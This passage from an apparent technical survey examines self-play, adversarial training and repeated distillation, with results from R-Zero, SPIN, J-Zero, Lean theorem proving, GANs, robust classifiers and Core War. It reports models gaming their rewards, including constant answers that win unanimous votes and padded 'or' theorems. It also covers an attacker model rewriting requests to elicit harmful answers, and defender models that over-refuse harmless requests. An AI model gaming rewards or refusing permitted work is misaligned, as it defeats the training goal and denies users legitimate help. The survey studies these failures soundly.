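*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems by running R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights. The study used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, to check the questions and answers. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the questions that passed R-Zero's agreement filter in round five, 27.6% were valid, so the filter made the training set worse. By round ten, the majority answer was correct on 2% of the valid questions, under strict marking.

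The model's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten. To find out how much the invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained the base model on a set of 1,273 questions and, separately, on a copy in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid ones. The final score was 49.91 with the repaired set and 46.54 with the original. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline, although the repairs may also have passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge.

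*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding that models trained for a long time on their own agreement learned to ignore the question and give the same answer every time. This earns the maximum reward under a voting rule because the vote is always unanimous.

### Why SPIN stops at human answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in 2024, uses human answers in each round of training. *SPADE* (2026) describes the model as learning to distinguish its own outputs from human demonstrations. Each round makes the human answers more likely and the previous model's answers less likely.

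For a prompt x, let y be a human answer and y′ an answer from the current model, p_t. SPIN chooses the next model p to minimise the average of

ℓ( λ log [p(y|x) / p_t(y|x)] − λ log [p(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x)] )

where λ is a positive constant and ℓ is a decreasing convex function, such as log(1 + e^(−u)). SPIN's authors, Zixiang Chen and colleagues, proved that this process has nothing left to gain only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones.

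If the two distributions match, y and y′ are interchangeable, so the expression inside ℓ averages to zero for any p. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss is then at least ℓ(0). Keeping p = p_t makes both logarithms zero, so the current model already achieves ℓ(0) and no other model can do better. If the distributions differ, shifting the model's probabilities slightly toward the human ones lowers the loss, provided the network can represent that shift.

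The theorem implies that SPIN can't improve a model beyond the quality of the human answers it trains on. If 10% of those answers contain a particular mistake, a model at the optimum also makes that mistake in 10% of its answers. SPIN always counts the human answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better, whereas the rules of Go let either player win.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared SPIN with other methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. SPIN raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.58 to 45.26, and R-Zero raised it to 48.94. In longer runs, SPIN's scores eventually fell. The theorem doesn't predict this decline, but it applies to exact training on the full distribution of answers, while real training uses a sample.

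### How long the gains last

An exact checker does not prevent a plateau. Wang and colleagues tracked six methods for 15 rounds, with Absolute Zero among their baselines, and accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined in every case. In the R-Zero run, the success rate on 500 held-out competition problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and ended at 28.9%. Over the same rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

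Research groups disagree about when R-Zero peaks. Li and colleagues put the peak at round three, Wang and colleagues at round four, and Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, at round two. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar timing for a related method, in which two Qwen mathematics models trained on their own majority answers. Their scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6 by round three, and further rounds added little or lowered them.

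A self-play loop may raise a model's scores without enabling it to solve new problems. Chae and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder models trained with Absolute Zero to the original models, at three and seven billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem and the originals did better with many, though the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant. This pattern suggests that Absolute Zero made the models more reliable on problems the originals could already solve.

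Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't find solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. Almost no text has a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is that training can't reward a solution the model never generates. Practice on easier problems might still lead the model to generate it, and this is the main hope for self-play.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives an unusually clear view of the gain per turn when the checker is exact. A four-billion-weight model trained only on tasks it had written, with answers from an interpreter. The exam had 889 tasks, none of which the starting model solved. These are the combined results of three separate runs:

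| Generation | Newly solved | No longer solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| 2 | 95 | 26 | 172 |
| 3 | 103 | 66 | 209 |

The net gain shrank from 103 to 69 to 37 over three generations because the model forgot more of the tasks it could already solve, while the number of newly solved tasks hardly changed. If this pattern continued over more generations, replaying old tasks might help more than finding better new ones. Such gains can easily be misleading, since most of the improvement measured in an earlier version of the experiment came from the model adapting to the format of the test.

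### Repeated problems in disguise

Another cause, along with forgetting, is that proposers tend to settle on a few kinds of problem that reliably earn a reward. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, calls this curriculum collapse.

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so a proposer can avoid it by changing names and numbers. Li and colleagues sorted 200 questions from round five by the mathematics they required, and three types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero's measure had split the most common type into 22 apparently different groups. This made the penalty much weaker, because it depends on the size of the group.

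R-Zero's repetition penalty also covers only the current batch. Li, He and colleagues found that the proposer increasingly returned to questions like those of earlier rounds, even as its measured repetition fell. This resembles the rock-paper-scissors cycle in games, where each version looks new only when compared with the one before it.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much new material each round contains. They train a small language model on the questions and answers of round t − 1, then compute its average surprise per word fragment on the data from both rounds. The "learnable information gain", C_t, is the surprise on round t minus the surprise on round t − 1. If the small model fits its data exactly, then

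C_t = KL(D_t ‖ D_{t−1}) + H(D_t) − H(D_{t−1})

Here D_t is the distribution of round t's data, KL measures how much it differs from the previous round's, and H is entropy, a measure of variety. In the R-Zero run, C_t reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, C_t fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training once C_t had stayed below the threshold for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.32, compared with 39.01 for running to the end.

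C_t is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model has nothing left to learn. It can be zero even when a round contains new material, if a fall in variety cancels it out. And because C_t compares only neighbouring rounds, a proposer could keep it positive forever by alternating between two stale sets of questions.

### Attempts to lengthen the run

Most repairs target the questions. R-Diverse stores past problems and uses a separate model to turn each question into a short program that solves it. The proposer loses reward if that program resembles earlier ones, so a problem about chickens and rabbits counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels. Li, He and colleagues report an average score of 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five, compared with R-Zero's best of 49.07. In the comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues, however, R-Diverse beat R-Zero by only 0.7 points.

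Mishra's method, Prism, uses a fixed map of 128 topic clusters to reward problems from neglected areas of mathematics. It scored about four points above R-Zero on AMC, a set of competition problems.

Li, Huang and colleagues built R-Quest, which trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeats. R-Quest prevented the collapse, staying above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and finishing at its peak of 51.92. But its scores still saturated, reaching 51.64 within the first five rounds and gaining only 0.28 points in the other five. A stricter novelty check reduced repetition further but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

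In SPICE (2025), the proposer writes questions about passages from a collection of documents. An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests why this could help. They asked several leading models to write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each produced. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. The number rose to 29 when prompts drew on a whole set of human-written examples. Chu and colleagues object that such a loop remains tied to the resource it starts with, which limits how much a model can learn from it.

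SPIRAL (2025) trains a model without a proposer by having copies of it play zero-sum text games against each other, including tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker. The rules decide the winner, and the opponent improves along with the player, as in Go. Any gain in mathematics depends on skills carrying over from the games. In the comparison by Li, He and colleagues, SPIRAL raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.58 to 47.00, slightly more than Absolute Zero and less than R-Zero.

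Advice and creative writing have no single correct answer to vote on. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a request and a hint, and gets a higher reward if the hint makes the solver's original answer less likely. The solver is then trained to prefer the answer it gives with the hint. Huang, Liu and colleagues say that the improvements compound, but they ran only two rounds. Between the two rounds, the average gain grew from 0.31 to 0.82 points on a Llama model but shrank from 1.01 to 0.47 on a Qwen model. When Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero for longer on Qwen models, performance peaked in round two.

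J-Zero, from Chu and colleagues, adds a judge that scores the answers and trains along with the other two models. The judge learns from pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solved sub-problems should beat one written in a single pass. This assumed ranking matched that of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, on only 21% of the pairs in round one, but on roughly 70–80% later. Scores on Qwen3-4B-Base rose in every round of the ten-round run, from 44.91 to 54.38 on checkable tasks and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, progress levelled off after three rounds.

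J-Zero is the best evidence that improving the checker can extend a self-play run. But its judge started as an existing reward model, already trained on preference data that people and AI had selected. It had eight billion weights, twice as many as the solver. Some of the progress over the ten rounds may come from transferring what the judge had already learned to the solver.

| Repair | Effect on the run | What it lets in from outside |
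|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse: memory of past problems | Still gaining at round 5 | A code-writing model and a model that compares programs |
| Prism: reward for neglected topics | Higher scores, effect on length unclear | A topic map built from about 12,500 existing problems |
| R-Quest: validity and novelty checks | No collapse by round 10, but almost no gain after round 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol's labels and answers for the solver's initial training |
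| SPICE: questions from documents | Unclear, absent from the ten-round comparisons | A large body of text |
| SPIRAL: zero-sum games | Unclear, absent from the ten-round comparisons | The games and their rules |
| G-Zero: hints | Peaked at round 2 | Instructions listing the kinds of request to write |
| J-Zero: a judge that also trains | Still gaining at round 10 | A trained reward model |

### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

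Formal mathematics removes both of R-Zero's weaknesses. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a wrong proof earns no reward, and neither does any attempt to prove a false statement, because no valid proof exists. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest self-play run of that year, also in formal mathematics.

Training starts with 3,323 problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the proposer writes an easier, related problem for every problem that the solver has not yet solved. The solver tries each original and new problem eight times. A third copy of the model, the Guide, rates how relevant and cleanly stated each new problem is. The proposer's reward is this rating multiplied by 1 − s, where s is again the solver's success rate. The proposer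 earns nothing for problems that the solver never solves or for the easiest 30%.

After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion weights solved with four attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems had left 1,346 unsolved after four million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of those, but it used eight million attempts. This is some of the best evidence that self-play can extend what a model can prove, because the easier problems led the solver to proofs it wasn't finding directly.

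The experiment also shows that checking proofs in Lean doesn't ensure that the theorems are worth proving. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems with many alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its problems took this form, compared with under 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of the new problems, but doing so helped it less with the original ones.

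The Guide slowed this drift but did not produce open-ended growth. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved and estimated that the share would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The type of curve they chose always has a ceiling, so the fit can't prove that one exists. The two estimates also differ by only slightly more than the 1.1% by which the fitted ceiling varied when they dropped data points. They suspect that harder problems will need a Guide that also learns.

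*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) comes closest to a proof of compounding. It treats theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. The proposer takes a random walk along the links from theorems already proved, and the prover trains on the theorems the proposer finds. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. For example, if every set of proved theorems is linked to enough unproved ones to add 10% to its size, each round can multiply the total by 1.1.

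However, the number of theorems can overstate a prover's progress. In a network that branches in two at every step, a prover that gets one step further from its starting point each turn doubles its number of theorems, while the depth it can reach grows only linearly. The result also depends on assumptions about how well training generalises and how the proposer explores. Chen and Li propose a diversity measure to counter proposers that drift toward artificially complex theorems.

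### The four questions

In self-play, a language model trains on problems it wrote, its attempts to solve them, and a reward for each attempt. The improvement is stored in the model's weights, although later rounds can overwrite it.

All these loops depend on a model that has already learned from human text. The exact checkers also come from outside the loops, as do SPIN's human answers, the 3,323 problems in the Lean experiment, and the reward model that became J-Zero's judge. When Wang and colleagues added outside data once their loop had stopped learning, the average mathematics score rose by another 2.12 points.

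The gain per round usually shrinks within five rounds, and it often becomes negative in loops that rely on voting. Better checks on questions and answers can keep a loop from collapsing for ten rounds or more. J-Zero was still improving when its run ended, but nobody has shown that it gains a constant percentage each round. The long Lean run appears to be approaching a limit.

The improving ability drives part of the loop more directly than in Go. In Absolute Zero, one model both writes the programs and solves the tasks, so better coding can lead to better practice material. In R-Quest, the solver's accuracy at judging questions rose from 65% to 73% over ten rounds, and freezing the judge lowered the final scores. But skill at solving problems does not reliably bring skill at choosing useful ones, as the Lean proposer showed. In all of these systems, people designed the rewards and the training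 method, which do not improve as the model does.

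## Adversarial training

Adversarial training sets two systems against each other and trains at least one of them on its defeats. Self-play does this too, but its goal is to win. In adversarial training, the contest serves another goal, usually to make a model's output match a body of data or to make the model resist attack. This goal often determines where a perfect training run would end.

### A contest that ends at the data

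A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce realistic images or other data. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. In each turn of the loop, the discriminator trains on a mixture of real and generated images, and the generator then adjusts its weights so that its images get higher estimates.

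Let G(z) be the image the generator makes from random numbers z, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate for image x. The two networks play the game

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random numbers. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by fooling the discriminator.

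*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, proves where this game ends. Suppose image x has probability p_data(x) among real images and p_g(x) among generated ones. For each x, the discriminator maximises p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, for example, the best estimate is 75%. Putting D* back into the objective leaves the generator to minimise

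−log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator's best output is then 50% for every sample.

Once the generator's output matches the training data, the two networks in a GAN have nothing left to learn from each other. SPIN, which trains a language model against human answers, stops improving at the same kind of point. A GAN trained on blurry photographs will at best produce equally blurry ones, because the discriminator would classify a sharp image as fake.

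The proof assumes that the discriminator finds its best response to each generator and that the generator can produce any distribution. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) points out that networks with a finite number of weights may be unable to represent the data distribution. In practice, the two networks also take small steps in response to each other, which can make them circle the solution without reaching it.

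A game with two numbers shows how this happens. One player changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow the slope simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, x falls by 0.1y and y rises by 0.1x each step. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by exactly 1% per step, so the players spiral outward even though each always moves in the direction that improves its own result.

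GANs can also undergo mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the data. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes only cats. The best discriminator then gives a cat image a one-third probability of being real and a dog image a probability of 1. Against this discriminator, the generator does best by switching entirely to dogs, and once the discriminator adapts, the generator can switch back to cats. Every image may look convincing, even though the generator always leaves out one of the two animals.

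### Training classifiers on attacks

The other classic use of adversarial training is to defend image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person would barely notice. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary model that labels 94.78% of normal test images correctly and none under attack. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

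Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the standard defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It chooses the weights θ to solve

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier and L its error. S is the set of allowed changes δ. On CIFAR-10, δ can usually change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

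In each turn, an attack algorithm starts from a random small change and takes about ten steps. Each step moves every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. The classifier trains on the resulting images with their original labels, and the next attack targets the updated weights. The attack algorithm finds different changes as the classifier changes, but the algorithm stays the same and does not improve.

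Using a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as normal. A one-step attack takes much less, but the classifier may learn to resist only that attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model trained on one-step attacks at twice the usual limit scored 74.61% on normal images and 0.00% against a stronger set of attacks. KataGo's defences had a milder form of this problem, since they worked better against the rings it had trained on than against new ones.

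*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast training setup its authors know of still collapses in about half its runs. A safeguard prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs that used it, and the models averaged 50.45% accuracy under attack. Slower training with multi-step attacks still did better.

### How far robustness scales

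With a strong attack in the loop, robustness does grow with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the error with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D, here, the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E is a floor that neither can lower. Better synthetic images lower the floor. At a budget of 10^25 operations, the fits predict that perfect images would reduce the error by 0.07 or 0.08, while unlimited scale with the existing images would reduce it by 0.05 to 0.08.

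Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model that scored 93.68% on normal CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The second figure remains the top robust accuracy in RobustBench's table. Training took more than 10^21 operations. The fitted curve for robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance, about 17 points above this model, would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited data, up to a billion times as many as this model took. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong about the exact figure, but it makes steady gains from scale alone very unlikely.

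Faulty test images are part of the reason the score can't reach 100%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best model and judged 727 invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full test, assuming they got every image right that the model did. Removing the invalid images raises the human estimate to 96.46% and the model's score to 79.49%. The model still trails people by 17 points, which the faulty images don't explain.

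Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give more recent results. The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to create images by removing noise. Huang, Chen and Lin also train the classifier to make its internal representation of each image resemble a diffusion model's. The table adds Bartoldson and colleagues' best model to their CIFAR-10 comparison:

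| Classifier | Synthetic images | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer with matched representations | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

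Accuracy under attack rises by 8 points with the first million synthetic images and by 4 with the next 19 million. Network size and training time also change between rows, so the gains can't all be attributed to the images, but each further gain clearly requires far more resources. In Huang, Chen and Lin's CIFAR-10 experiments, the diffusion model helped the classifier learn more from the original data and needed no additional real images.

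More rounds of training on the same data can make the classifier worse. Huang, Chen and Lin describe this as a known problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while training error keeps decreasing. Synthetic data is arguably the most effective remedy so far.

Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top score under attack that Croce and colleagues list is 42.66%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the top score is 59.68%, though attacks there can change images only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

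Reported robustness records depend on the attack used to measure them. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported raising the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% by blocking small variations in the internal signals of trained classifiers. RobustBench lists the modified model at 73.10%, below the original. Its other five MeanSparse entries also score lower than the models they modify. RobustBench invites attacks tailored to each defence because a defence may weaken the standard attacks without making the model more robust.

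### What robustness costs

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on normal images, but the size of the drop depends on which ordinary model is the baseline. RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78%, only 2.3 points above the robust version trained with 20 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses a better ordinary classifier that scores 99.44%, and the two best robust models in the table score 4.3 and 5.8 points below it. *VanillaBench* also finds a substantial drop when it compares ordinary and robust models of the same design.

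*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported that adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 10% for three models that had scored between 80% and 83% with ordinary training.

Resistance to tiny pixel changes also does not guarantee resistance to other disturbances. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of images in heavy artificial fog, while three robust ones scored between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, so models gain some general skill from the loop, but they mostly learn to handle the kinds of change its attacks test.

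### Attacker and defender language models

With language models, the attacker can learn too. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker rewrites requests to draw out harmful answers, while a defender learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The study compares training the attacker and defender at the same time with training only one of them.

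When only the attacker trained, it kept beating the fixed defender, but increasingly by changing what the original requests asked for rather than finding a broader range of attacks. When only the defender trained, it quickly became almost perfect against the fixed attacks but did poorly on safety tests that differed from its training. Training both was slower at first, but attack success fell and the defender generalised better. The unfamiliar tests are important here because the defender trained on fixed attacks would have looked better on training scores alone.

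A defender can also reduce attack success by refusing nearly everything, so, as with image classifiers, resistance to attack is only an improvement if the model remains useful. Some jointly trained Llama 3.1 models refused too much in this way, scoring only 0.528 and 0.470 for complying with harmless requests. Letting the models reason privately before answering, together with some training on examples, raised these scores to 0.936 and 0.806 while preserving safety, though the effect varied between model families.

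### Adversaries that build tasks

An adversary can also create tasks for a learner, but the easiest way to defeat the learner is to give it an impossible task, which teaches it nothing.

PAIRED, introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), avoids this by adding a second agent. A builder creates environments, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The builder's reward is the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The reward is zero for an impossible maze, which both agents fail, and for a trivial maze, which both solve. It is 0.5 for a maze that the antagonist solves 80% of the time and the protagonist 30%. As the protagonist masters simple environments, the builder must find harder ones that the antagonist can still solve.

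Agents trained with PAIRED learned more complex behaviour than agents trained in random environments or against a builder that minimised their score. They also did better in new environments without further training, so their skill extended beyond the builder's tasks. But if the protagonist comes to match the antagonist everywhere, regret is zero and the builder has no training signal.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, took a more open-ended approach. POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes its three steps:

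1. Create. The program makes altered copies of courses whose walkers have reached a minimum score.
2. Optimise. Each walker trains on its own course.
3. Transfer. Every walker tries every course, and a copy of the best one replaces the walker paired with that course.

A walker that learned to cross gaps on one course may replace a walker that is stuck on another. Many of POET's courses were too hard for walkers trained directly on them, or even on a series of courses leading straight to them. This is strong evidence that POET's walkers gained useful skills from courses that were not on a direct path to the target.

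POET is weaker evidence for unlimited progress. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original obstacle courses were a limited domain and that no general measure of open-ended progress existed. New and more complicated courses can keep appearing even if the walkers' general ability has stopped growing.

### Competing programs in Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, offers an independent measure. Players write small programs, called warriors, that share a computer's memory and are designed to crash each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve new warriors. In each round, the model generates edits, battles determine which versions do best, and the search keeps strong warriors with different styles. The round's champion joins the opponents for the next round.

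The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in place. Biologists use the name for species that must keep adapting to one another without gaining any advantage. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the warriors were really improving by testing them against human-written warriors not used in training.

A single round mostly produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human programs. Together these warriors defeated or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but each one alone managed only 27.9% on average. The researchers then ran several rounds from each of 96 starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs. The average share that a champion defeated or tied rose over the rounds, so general skill grew, at least within Core War. One warrior defeated 80% of the human programs outright.

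Using up to ten past champions as opponents in each round, instead of only the latest, also reduced cycling. The number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77%.

But the warriors' behaviour changed less with each round, and warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, though their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowdown, because the newest champion is one of three opponents in round three but one of ten in round ten, so each round changes the challenge less than the one before. The language model's weights also stay fixed, so better warriors do not make it better at writing the next one.

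### The four questions

Adversarial training feeds failures back as input: generated images that the discriminator caught, altered images that fooled a classifier, or requests that got past a defender. In POET, PAIRED and Core War, the loop also feeds back new tasks or opponents. Most of these systems store the improvement in their weights, but Core War stores it in the programs themselves.

Each loop needs something external to define success. A GAN needs real data, and a robust classifier needs labelled images and a limit on the attacker's changes. Language-model defenders need a standard of harm, and the agents in POET and PAIRED need a simulator. Core War needs both its simulator and a language model that can already write code.

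Where there are measurements or theoretical predictions, the gain from each turn of the loop shrinks. In theory, a perfect GAN stops improving once its output matches the distribution of its training data. Robust accuracy grows more and more slowly with scale, and overfitting can make later turns harmful. Core War's champions became more general, but their behaviour changed less from round to round. POET might keep producing new challenges for much longer, but there is no common scale to show whether its gains grow, hold steady or shrink.

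In these loops, a model's improvement feeds back only by making it a harder opponent. A better discriminator gives the generator more precise corrections, and a better defender forces an attacker to find new weaknesses. Neither the discriminator nor the defender learns to design a better network or training method. A robust classifier does not improve its attacker's algorithm, and a champion Core War program cannot improve the language model that wrote it.

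## Repeated distillation

Distillation becomes a loop when the student goes on to teach the next model. A student sometimes outperforms its teacher, and the improvement can continue for a few generations, even though each model learns by imitating the last and no opponent creates new situations.

### What a student learns from

An image classifier gives a probability to every class it knows. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities therefore show which classes resemble each other, while an ordinary label contains only the right answer.

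The student trains on a mixture of the two. If y is the correct label, q the teacher's probabilities and p the student's, the loss is

(1 − ξ) · CE(y, p) + ξ · CE(q, p)

The cross-entropy CE(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ is smallest when b equals a. The weight ξ sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the labels, ranging from 0 (labels only) to 1 (teacher only).

A confident teacher's probabilities for wrong classes may be too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Two classes whose scores differ by 6 have probabilities in the ratio 403 to 1 at T = 1, but only 7.4 to 1 at T = 3.

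On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. After learning from the large network's softened outputs, the small one made 74. Another student network never saw a 3 during distillation, but it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected its bias against that class.

These students came close to their teachers without passing them. A student might do better for several reasons. Soft targets discourage it from memorising doubtful or wrong labels. A teacher also averages over noise in the labels. If one of ten nearly identical pictures is mislabelled, a well-regularised teacher will give all ten roughly a 90% chance of belonging to the right class, so the student isn't trained on the wrong label. A larger student may also have capacity that its teacher lacked.

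Researchers don't agree on which explanation matters most. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that students learn from similarities between classes by shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers, which destroys that information. All four students still beat their teachers, though by less than students that learned from the intact probabilities, so similarity is at most part of the explanation.

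### Born-again networks

Furlanello and colleagues gave each student network the same architecture as its teacher. Each student started from random weights and learned to match its teacher's outputs on the same images. In the chains below, only the original network trained on the labels. The figures are error rates on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

| Size of network (weights) | Original | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
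|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.50% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | – |

The first generation cut the error by 0.84 points on average and the second by 0.13. In the third, two networks improved and one got worse. Furlanello and colleagues conclude that the gains saturate after a few generations, but these chains are too noisy to show exactly when. Two students of the smallest network's original teacher differed only in their random starting weights, but their error rates were 16.95% and 17.61%, a gap as large as a typical generation's gain.

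On CIFAR-10, an easier test with less room for improvement, five of the eight students beat their teachers. The three that did worse had the three most accurate teachers.

### Why further rounds hurt

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains both the early gains and the later losses. Regularization is any pressure during training toward simpler functions. In the paper's setting, each model is the simplest function that fits its targets to within a fixed tolerance. Its predictions become the next model's targets, so every round simplifies the function further.

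Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line or plane with a penalty on large coefficients, shows the mechanism. Split the training labels into independent components, and let s measure how strongly the input data support one of them. If z is the component's size in the labels, ridge regression chooses the coefficient θ that minimises

(z − √s · θ)² + cθ²

where c is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a fitted value of

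√s · θ = z · s/(s + c)

Each fit therefore multiplies the component by s/(s + c). With c = 1, a strong component (s = 9) keeps 90% of its size after each fit, and a weak one (s = 1) keeps 50%.

Suppose the true value is 10 in the strong component and 0 in the weak one, and noise has added 4 to the weak one. The table shows what remains of each component after repeated fits, and the total squared distance from the truth. The first fit is ordinary training on the labels, and self-distillation starts with the second.

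| Fits | Share of strong component kept | Share of weak component kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the labels) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 7.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 16.79 |

The first round of self-distillation helps because it removes more noise than signal. After that, little noise is left, and each round mostly removes signal. By the fifth fit, the model is further from the truth than the noisy labels were.

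In the full theory, c changes from round to round, but every component still shrinks, and weak ones shrink fastest. Eventually the targets are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them within the tolerance, and all later models are zero too. In one example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits. Both the gains and the losses come from imperfect copying, because if the tolerance were zero, every model would reproduce its targets perfectly and nothing would change.

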